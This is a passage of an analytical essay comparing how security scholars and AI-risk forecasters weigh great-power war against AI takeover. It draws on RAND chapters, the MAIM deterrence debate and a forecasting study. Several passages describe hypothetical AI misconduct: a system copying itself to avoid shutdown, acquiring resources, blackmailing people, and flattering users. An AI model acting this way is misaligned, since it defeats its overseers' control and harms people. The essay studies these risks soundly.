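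The table supports the timelines explanation only weakly, because the pattern depends mostly on Brundage. He has the earliest date for AGI and says the most about losing control, while Kreps has the latest and says almost nothing about it. But Brundage is also the only one who has worked at an AI company, which could explain his interest just as well. Vaynman and Volpe expect AGI within ten years, yet they chose to write about arms control.

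What the authors leave out is weak evidence in any case. RAND and Perry World House asked them how competition for AGI might affect international security, and the editors explain that "stability" generally refers to conflict between states. A scholar who privately feared takeover most could have written any of these chapters. (The donors to RAND's AGI programme include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long worried about misaligned AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.)

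Mueller's footnote is more informative because he mentions the danger and assesses it. He sets aside the possibility that AI could gain control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, calling it unlikely and avoidable "at least in the near term". The qualification suggests that timing matters to him, and "avoidable" suggests that he also thinks people can prevent it. However, he was judging something narrower than takeover, which need not involve a war.

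### Whether a faster race is more dangerous

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how advanced their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other's intentions poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Much AI progress is hidden in code and data, and a state that can't tell whether a rival's new system is defensive will assume the worst. If this uncertain period is the problem, it is better to get through it quickly.

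Kreps also thinks AGI could make war less likely. A government could use it to simulate how sanctions would affect an economy, or how a rival would interpret a blockade. If both sides ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them. She doesn't expect the two sides to share a single system.

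To illustrate Kreps's argument, suppose a faster race shortens the uncertain period from twenty years to five. The total risk of war falls only if the annual risk rises less than fourfold. Kreps assumes the annual risk won't rise much because she assumes rivals can see each other's test results and roughly how much computing power each is using. She admits that China, or any state hoping for a temporary advantage, might prefer secrecy.

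Brundage thinks speed makes each year much more dangerous. He notes that AI companies used to hold finished models back for months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and under their own safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if others do. He expects governments to do the same, because they will come to see being more cautious than a rival as too great a disadvantage.

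He describes four kinds of crisis that could follow. One is a flash war between automated weapons, the military equivalent of the stock market crash of May 2010. A state might also attack a rival's AI programme, terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, or people might lose control of an advanced system. Brundage explains that it is becoming easier to build systems that recognise what people want, but harder to be sure that they will pursue it. A system whose only goal was to advance mathematics might copy itself onto other computers to avoid being interrupted.

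Brundage doesn't rank the four risks, and he sees little need to, because they share a cause and a remedy. He wants safety standards that inspectors can verify and that states have a reason to follow. As a last resort, a coalition could threaten military action against a state that, for example, removed human oversight from AI systems doing dangerous research. So he would accept some risk of war to prevent a loss of control, though he stresses that such threats would enforce agreed rules, unlike an ordinary first strike.

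Brundage's evidence shows that companies hurry when they compete, but not that governments would take similar risks with their armed forces. Kreps's case has a larger gap, because states in a race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. Brundage fears haste and Kreps fears ignorance, and a fast, secret race would involve both.

Kreps doesn't expect AGI soon, but she says that if it came sooner and in the open, she would expect less danger of war. Takeover still wouldn't replace war as her main worry, because she defines AGI as "a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning", and such an engine has no aims of its own. She therefore disagrees with alignment researchers about what kind of thing AGI will be, and a change in her timeline wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

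### How an expected shift in power leads to an attack

Mueller and Brundage both discuss preventive war, but Brundage calls it "preemptive". Mueller reserves "preemptive" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack.

A preventive war starts with an expected shift in power. Suppose everything that two states, A and B, disagree about is worth 100 points, and they now share it equally. Each would have an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 points to the destruction, so war is worth 30 points to each, and peace is worth 50. Then A's leaders begin to think that B may soon have AGI and be able to take everything. If they put the probability of this at *q*, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *q*) to A, which is less than the 30 points war is worth when *q* is above 40%.

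B could try to prevent the attack by promising to give A 35 points once B has AGI. That would leave B with 65, and both would do better than in a war, which would leave them with 30 each. But nothing would force B to keep its word once it had AGI, and A's leaders know that. Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" made this problem central to the modern theory of war.

Vaynman and Volpe explain why promises about AI are especially hard to trust. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's army. But AI is used throughout civilian and military life, so an inspector who saw enough to check a promise would also see military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members make their military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or digital watermarks.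 That would make some promises easier to check, but it wouldn't stop a state from breaking them once it was far ahead.

The last step is that A has limited time to attack. If A could attack just as easily next year, its leaders could wait to see whether B's programme was succeeding, but if B will soon be too strong to attack, they have to decide now with the information they have. If they attack when they put the probability of domination at just over 40%, and their estimates are accurate, nearly six in ten of the wars they start will be against a rival that would not have dominated them.

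Faster expected progress raises the risk at every step. A small lead in AI could become a large lead in weapons, so *q* goes up. Diplomats have less time to design an agreement that both sides can verify, and intelligence agencies have less time to find out whether the threat is real. The exception is a leap so sudden that A notices too late to respond, as in Cotra's fast case.

The harm A would suffer from fighting matters as much as the pace. If a war might turn nuclear and would lose A 60 points on average, fighting would be worth −10, so A would do better to wait even if it were certain to lose everything. Sabotage would do A much less harm. If a cyberattack lost A only 5 points and reliably preserved the current balance, it would be worth 45, and A's leaders would order it once *q* passed 10%. If it had a one-in-five chance of leading to nuclear war, they would hold back until *q* reached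 about a third. War over AGI is therefore most likely to begin with a small attack that its planners don't expect to escalate.

Mueller reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks great powers will remain easy to deter from major wars because the harm they would suffer is obvious. Limited attacks on targets such as power lines, chip factories, data centres and researchers are harder to prevent, especially if the attacker hopes to avoid blame. Small wars can also escalate into major ones.

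He also thinks leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress, even mistaken ones, matter more than the pace itself. He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military power, though he concedes that the government has less influence over these beliefs than companies looking for investors do.

Mueller doesn't assume that China's leaders feel this pressure. They might be content to let American companies build AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. If so, *q* could stay low in Beijing however fast American AI improved.

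### Why Fearon fears terrorists more than great powers

Fearon doubts that power would shift as much as all this assumes. He thinks AGI would not allow one state to conquer another that had well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A country that grew enormously rich through AGI would be no more able to invade it than the United States is today.

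A state trying to escape nuclear deterrence would need to destroy all its enemy's weapons at once or block all of them in flight. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles, then complete thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The enemy could add decoys, or choose its plans by tossing a coin in private. Blocking the weapons is harder still, because even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in the way drugs are. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous in themselves, and that nuclear states could still stumble into war during a crisis over somewhere like Taiwan.

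He worries more that AGI would give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. If anyone could design and release a deadly pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including the difficulty of protecting their own citizens from infection. He also worries about propaganda that would leave people too distrustful of each other to deal with any of these problems.

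Fearon takes both AGI and superintelligence seriously and ranks misuse first, ahead of great-power war. He thinks shorter timelines might well be more destabilising. Governments could panic, and malicious users could get hold of the technology before anyone regulated it, but neither effect would lead him to rank takeover first.

But Fearon has not ranked takeover low either. He works from a list of five problems that RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd drew up in February 2025. The fourth is that AGI might lead to artificial entities with their own agency that threaten global security. Fearon says he has no considered views on this problem, so he ranks only the other four.

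The rest of his chapter suggests what might change his mind. He complains that debates about AGI resemble Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. One person imagines a new power for AGI, another suggests a defence, and the first imagines a greater power. He admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and adds that nuclear weapons might not even be "a top-five problem" in that case. Apparently he would reorder the risks if he thought AI could manipulate people that well, but he considers such powers fanciful. His ranking therefore depends on the limit of what AI can do, and forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive could still disagree widely about that limit.

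His argument about deterrence also doesn't carry over to takeover. Nuclear weapons protect a state because its enemies don't want to lose their cities. The loss of cities might not matter to an AI system pursuing its own goals, and Brundage warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation as humans are. The system might also belong to the state it was trying to overpower, and a government can't fire nuclear missiles at its own data centres without destroying part of its own country.

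### Mutual sabotage and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a much larger shift in power than Fearon does. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. None of them is a security analyst by profession, but their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is mostly about rivalry between states. Hendrycks's role in writing it is some evidence that short timelines don't make people neglect war.

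"Superintelligence Strategy" names three dangers: rival states could use superintelligence to dominate others, terrorists could use AI in attacks, and people could lose control of it. Its central idea is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling the training of its models or by physically damaging its data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from trying.

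Fear of takeover is part of the reason states would sabotage a rival's work on superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues say a national crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to escalation and at worst to omnicide, the death of everyone. They therefore consider conflict the most likely danger but not the most severe, so their focus on it doesn't show that they fear takeover less.

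*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises about artificial superintelligence (ASI): China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has ASI, China will act to prevent that, and the United States will back down to avoid a third world war. If all three are true, the United States won't develop ASI alone. A separate conclusion is that this would be good, because the safest path is for the two countries to advance slowly together.

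The argument is risky because each premise depends on the one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three premises hold is then about 34%. There is also about a 15% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down, which would leave two nuclear powers in a confrontation over data centres. Deterrence can therefore be the most likely way to avoid a race and still carry a substantial risk of war.

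Critics have attacked several parts of the chain. Fearon's argument implies that the first premise is wrong, or at least that China would be wrong to believe it. Two other critics doubt that states could recognise the moment to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while progress towards superintelligence has nothing so obvious. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would struggle to see how far their rivals had got. A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack for no reason.

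RAND's Michael Mazarr made similar objections with Mueller and another colleague, and he repeats them and adds others in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of sites in the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. A state might also respond to the threat by racing to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace lasted when neither side could get away with striking first, and MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

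The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on misaligned AI, has criticised the proposal too. Its paper *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet established conditions for successful deterrence, which come partly from Mazarr's earlier work. People from both professions can therefore agree on why a deterrence scheme would fail, even if they disagree about which danger it should prevent.

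Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because no great power would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse towards sabotage into a framework for deterrence. They also answer the criticism about red lines by considering how MAIM might shape how states perceive risk.

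This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM would create the danger of war, since the incentive to attack comes from the expected shift in power, but it does less to show that the threat is believable. If China can't disable enough of the American AI industry to matter, its leaders may still be frightened, but they would have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something much more dangerous than sabotage.

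### What RAND's researchers wrote next

In 2018, RAND's researchers were asking whether AI that tracked missile launchers could undermine nuclear deterrence. By 2025, RAND had a programme on the geopolitics of AGI, and loss of control was on lists of national security problems, including Mitre and Predd's. Three more recent RAND papers give some idea of where loss of control ranks. They come from a single institution whose researchers read each other's work and write together, so they can't be taken to represent the whole profession.

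In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rank war first because of what leaders might believe, as Mueller did in an earlier chapter. They worry about an all-out race in which each state believes that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to work whatever course AGI takes, so they recommend making the American AI industry harder to knock out and preparing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

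Brian Jackson (2026) has different priorities. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* compares competition over AI to a marathon as well as a sprint, because a country's gains depend partly on how well it avoids accidents, misuse and disruption. In its summary of the findings, RAND says a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead if it recovers better from such problems, and that in the worst futures its survival might depend on this ability. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex systems. An accident that spreads through power grids and supply chains is not a war, and it isn't necessarily a takeover.

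Mazarr, whose essay seems to date from early 2026, comes closest to ranking loss of control above war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to become useful in some fields long before others. Like Horowitz and Kahn, he doubts that one breakthrough could give a state permanent dominance, so he sees less reason for its rivals to attack. He expects a long series of incidents, perhaps beginning within months. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen or attack vital infrastructure, or a model might cause harm without anyone telling it to. He thinks these accumulating dangers may matter more than preventive war.

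Mazarr ranks preventive war lower because he expects gradual progress, while Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around conflict because they fear a sudden leap. This is nearly the reverse of the popular explanation. Both treat superintelligence as a serious prospect, so they disagree more about takeoff speed than about arrival date.

Mazarr's incidents are not takeovers, however. He describes them as serious but separate dangers. His main remedy is to make society more resilient, with stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and work on keeping AI under control. An alignment researcher who feared a takeover would say that society might not get a chance to recover from one.

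Mazarr also considers the possibility that progress will be faster than he expects. He accepts that the temptation to attack could return if there were a single threshold on the way to superintelligence and one side thought it was about to be defeated. By his reasoning, preventive war would then rank higher among the risks again, but he doesn't say whether takeover would too.

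## Whether forecasters who agree on timelines agree on risk

Mazarr and Hendrycks seem to disagree mostly about takeoff speed, but neither gave probabilities, so nobody can say how much they would still disagree if they agreed on speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, run in April and May 2023, does include probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were seriously worried about it. They paid both groups to argue for eight weeks and repeatedly asked them what would change their minds.

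The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, not security analysts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the Persuasion Tournament. The concerned group, made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, was closer to the alignment researchers this question is about. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of its members. Neither group had to rank takeover against war, so the results bear mainly on how large people think the danger from AI is, and a ranking also requires knowing how large they think the danger from war is.

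### Eight weeks of argument

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views before looking together for the cruxes of their disagreement.

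Hardly anyone came to agree with the other group. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%, so the two groups' ranges still didn't overlap.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments can't account for most of a gap this large, though some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said for itself. Sceptics could explain why alignment is technically hard and why companies have reasons to hurry, and the concerned could explain why killing everyone on Earth would be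 difficult. A few people still felt misunderstood, and being able to summarise an argument isn't the same as finding it persuasive.

Scholars who do research with their intellectual opponents also often keep their opinions. In a survey of such scholars reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run studies together and look at the results, whereas the forecasters were arguing about the year 2100 and could not yet observe the outcome.

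The two groups' disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, which are proportionally closer than 20% and 0.12% but still very far apart.

### Agreement about powerful AI

The two groups gave similar probabilities of powerful AI by 2100, 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. The criterion was fairly demanding, since more than 60% of a panel of American economists would have to agree that such AI existed. If timelines meant only this probability, the timelines explanation would fail, because the sceptics' probability was slightly higher but their risk estimate was about 167 times lower.

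Participants on both sides of the disagreement about risk expected powerful AI this century, so someone can hold that expectation with either view of the danger. The disagreement itself is not a finding, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed about risk. Estimating how many people hold each combination of views would require a much larger and more random sample.

"By 2100" also covers a long period, and the groups agree less when the question is narrower. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070, a rate far above any in recorded history. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group (15%) was above the highest among the sceptics (11.2%). The sceptics either expected powerful AI to arrive mostly after 2070, or expected it earlier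 but thought the economy would still grow at roughly its usual rate.

The second possibility fits their other answers better. The sceptics didn't always expect slower progress in software. They gave a question on AI coding a 70% chance of resolving as yes by 2030, compared with 65% in the concerned group, and gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by then, compared with 10%. They were more doubtful than the concerned group about robots, giving a 5% chance that an AI system would be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions by 2030, compared with 20%.

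This helps to explain how the sceptics could expect powerful AI by 2100 but put the date of dominance at 2450, when the concerned group put it at 2045. In forum posts and follow-up calls, sceptics gave several reasons:

- Even an AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks may leave a long tail of important ones that need people, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Physical skills are harder for machines than intellectual ones, and an AI would need them to control resources in the physical world.
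- AI may run out of useful training data, because there is only so much to learn from reading text.
- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% in the concerned group.

Three of the 11 sceptics answered that AI would never become dominant, which implies they gave it less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

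The concerned group had replies to most of this. An AI wouldn't need robots if it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. Once AI matched human researchers, it would also be cheaper and faster, so the next advances would come sooner. Still, one of them said the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it takes to fit a new technology into an economy.

So the groups did have different timelines, if "timelines" means the date of dominance. One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He argued that AGI would take longer than people thought, that a superintelligence would then take time to become misaligned, and that it would then need a long time to kill everybody. He didn't deny that this could happen, only that it could all happen before 2100.

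### A thousand years of bad outcomes

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers ran a survey about the longer term. It asked about six bad outcomes: extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that an AI causes on purpose, extinction that an AI causes by accident, the loss of half the population, and two kinds of collapse in human well-being, one from misuse and one from misalignment or accidents. The median forecasts for at least one of these happening were as follows.

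| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because medians don't have to add up.)

The two groups' total estimates of the risk over a thousand years are fairly similar, and they differ mainly about when catastrophe would come. The concerned group places nearly all of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics place most of it later. This is the study's strongest support for the timelines explanation. If catastrophe becomes possible only once AI is very powerful, and the sceptics expect such AI four centuries later than the concerned group does, they should also expect catastrophe later. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) chose as its idea of the week the finding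 that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years.

But two people can give the same total and fear different things. The survey broke down the outcomes before 2100. The sceptics' median for a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI was 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group. For extinction that an AI causes on purpose, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. The published medians for later centuries combine all six outcomes, so a sceptic who mainly fears that governments will use AI to make life miserable and a concerned participant who mainly fears that AI will kill everyone could both report 35%. The agreement on 30% to 40% may therefore partly hide disagreement about which outcomes are likely.

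Thousand-year forecasts are also close to guesswork, as many participants admitted. Most evidence that some people forecast well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

### How the researchers measured a crux

If the groups differed only over timing, some early sign of fast or slow progress should bring them together. To find one, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and 33 of these became quick questions meant to take each forecaster about ten minutes apiece. Four questions got about an hour each. For each, forecasters gave the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers used those two numbers and the forecaster's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the answer was no.

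They then calculated each question's "value of information", meaning how much the forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. Their published figures match a standard formula from information theory, which measures how uncertain someone with probability *p* is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

A person's uncertainty about an event is zero when they give it a probability of 0 or 1 and largest when they give it 50%. The value of a question is their uncertainty now minus their average uncertainty once they know the answer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that this will happen would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty would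 fall from 0.2173 to an average of 0.2128, a reduction of about 2%. Though small, a 2% reduction was enough to rank a question near the top for the concerned group.

A second measure, the "value of discrimination", estimates how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best-performing question, which was the strongest crux due by 2030 for 49 of the pairs, was whether METR, the evaluation group, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

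The pair in the middle of the distribution appear under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake's would barely change either way, so the gap would widen to about 30 points in the first case and narrow to about 19 in the second.

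To average those two results, the researchers needed one probability for a yes, so they combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap is a little under 22 points. By their own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or about 1.2 points, which is why they say one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap.

Almost all of the agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing is found, rather than from the two sides meeting in the middle. It also depends on the combined 22% being lower than Yael's own 31.5%. Weighted by Yael's own probability, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The 5% therefore reflects the small part of Yael's fear that depends on expecting these abilities sooner than the pair does on average.

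Any question due by 2030 would do badly at settling the disagreement, for several reasons. Events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about 2100. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%, or it would already be higher. People may also interpret the same event differently. Told that "an AI resisted being shut down", a worried person may picture it fending off a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people who disagree this much probably won't find a single question that would settle it, because if one existed, they would already disagree less.

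Several questions together might do better, but the researchers didn't ask what participants would think if two or three surprising things happened at once. The 5% is therefore a limit only on the individual questions they came up with, and there may be better ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a method that might help, in which experts arrange forecasting questions in a simplified network of probabilities.

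### When both groups assume the same future

Rosenberg and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a perfect timelines crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes transformative economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, almost all their disagreement goes away.

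This is the strict form of the timelines explanation, and the study contains a real version of it. The concerned group gave a 43% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and the sceptics gave 2%, much like Bob and Alice. But when both groups assumed that it would happen, the concerned group's median risk was 26% and the sceptics' was 0.5%. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer was expected to leave the middle pair about 5% further apart, which made the question one of the strongest divergent cruxes in the study.

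Other questions on the pace of progress gave similar results. The table shows each group's median chance that the event happens, then its median risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does. Without assuming any of these events, the groups put that risk at 25% and 0.1%.

| Assumption | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
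|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software unasked, by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level, by 2030 | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
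| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year, by 2030 | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

Both groups' risk estimates depend on the pace of AI progress. A collapse in investment, which would slow AI down, halves the sceptics' estimate and cuts the concerned group's by more than half. Explosive growth multiplies the sceptics' estimate by five, but the groups start so far apart that the concerned group's estimate is still about fifty times higher. Most of their disagreement therefore remains when both groups assume the same rate of progress.

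Answers to the growth question also show that people asked to assume the same fast pace can disagree about risk. Of the 22 participants, ten thought explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful. Others reasoned that the economy couldn't grow that fast unless somebody had learned to control the AI behind it. One concerned participant pointed out that humanity would also have survived a year with what was almost certainly superintelligence, which is reassuring in itself.

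Most of the disagreement remains under the assumptions in the table. A defender of the timelines explanation could fairly object that the researchers held the wrong timeline fixed. A sceptic can picture an economy growing by 15% a year with people still firmly in charge, and nobody asked the sceptics how great the risk would be if AI dominated the world by 2045. But that assumption is less modest than those in the table, and it would already settle most of the question of risk.

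### War in the worried group's forecasts

The question in the last row of the table was about any officially declared war between two of the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, whether or not AI was involved. The concerned group thought such a war nearly six times as likely as the sceptics did. Their median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 40% if the war happened and about 19% if it didn't. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, only the one about whether leading alignment researchers would change their minds was more informative to them.

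The people who feared AI most also took war seriously. They may have reasoned, as Ord does, that a government in a desperate war might hand its defence to an untested system. The sceptics worried little about either danger, which makes them doubtful stand-ins for security analysts, who are known for being alarmed about war.

The nearest the study came to a ranking was its survey on how AI might cause extinction by 2100.

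| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause it deliberately | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

The concerned group thought an AI 24 times as likely as people to cause extinction on purpose. The sceptics put people slightly ahead, at 0.03% to 0.02%, but that difference among 11 people is far too small to support the popular view that sceptics fear human decisions and alignment researchers fear machines' decisions. Also, a war would belong in the first row only if somebody had meant to wipe out humanity.

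The gaps between the groups are more reliable than the order in which the sceptics rank the risks. The groups' medians differ by a factor of about 17 for deliberate human use of AI and by a factor of 600 for an AI that intends extinction, so they disagree mostly about what machines will do, and much less about what people will do with them. When sceptics described what they expected from AI, one possibility was that civilisation would collapse, perhaps through war, and humanity would recover. That view of catastrophe puts war first, but nobody asked the sceptics how likely they thought it was compared with a takeover.

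### What each group counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues think four long-term disagreements divide the groups. The groups differ over how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Only the first is about timelines. The researchers also found differences underlying all four that had little to do with AI.

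The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim of extinction within 77 years would need very strong evidence. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. As humans spread across the continents, large mammals died out on most of them. Both are reasonable lessons from the past, but they give very different starting points for estimating the risk, and a forecast about 2030 can't settle which one to use.

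This creates a problem for the timelines explanation. Someone who presumes that the world changes slowly will expect AI dominance to come late and will also think extinction unlikely, so the two opinions will go together even if neither causes the other. If that person becomes convinced that one particular milestone is close, they will still hold the presumption, and may expect that the next milestone will be slow to arrive or that people will adapt in time.

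The groups also disagreed about long chains of reasoning. Sceptics said that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, so its probability must be small. A concerned participant made the reverse argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The choice of framing can change the estimate a lot, even when each step sounds reasonable. In an invented example, extinction takes five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, so its probability is about 3%. If survival instead takes five steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, humanity has about a 41% chance of not surviving.

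Sceptics distrusted this kind of theorising and wanted observed evidence. If evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which both groups gave a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2%. It would not change the sceptics' estimate, because the theoretical problem had never much worried them.

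*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), helps explain how two careful people can differ like this. Imagine a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. You could reasonably say one in six if asked how confident you should be of rolling a star, and four in six if asked whether a star could come up. The second number is higher because it includes the three sides nobody has been able to check. CSET argues that in AI risk, this kind of ignorance matters more than chance. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers is like the person who says one in six, while a concerned participant who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out is like the person who says four in six. The comparison is loose, since both groups thought they were giving ordinary probabilities. But if it holds, better forecasts of when AI will arrive won't do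 much to settle the disagreement, and somebody will have to investigate the dangers that haven't been ruled out.

The groups also differ in whom they trust. Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. If the superforecasters as a group came to put extinction at 5% or more, the sceptics would go from 0.1% to 1%. Deferring to colleagues isn't necessarily tribal, because a colleague's change of mind is a sign that something important has turned up. But it means a security analyst might be unmoved by an alignment researcher's timeline and persuaded by the same timeline from another security analyst.

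The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests personality as a possible reason for the disagreement. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. With only 22 people, this is weak evidence.

### Problems with the questions

The 405-year difference in dates of dominance is the study's most striking number, but also one of its least clear, because it depends on what counts as dominance. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as dominant if people followed the advice of AI systems that really represented their interests, gradually enhanced themselves until they had become artificial, or carefully chose AI successors to look after their resources. The reader suggested asking instead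 when AI will be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of field mice, which would measure capability rather than who is in charge.

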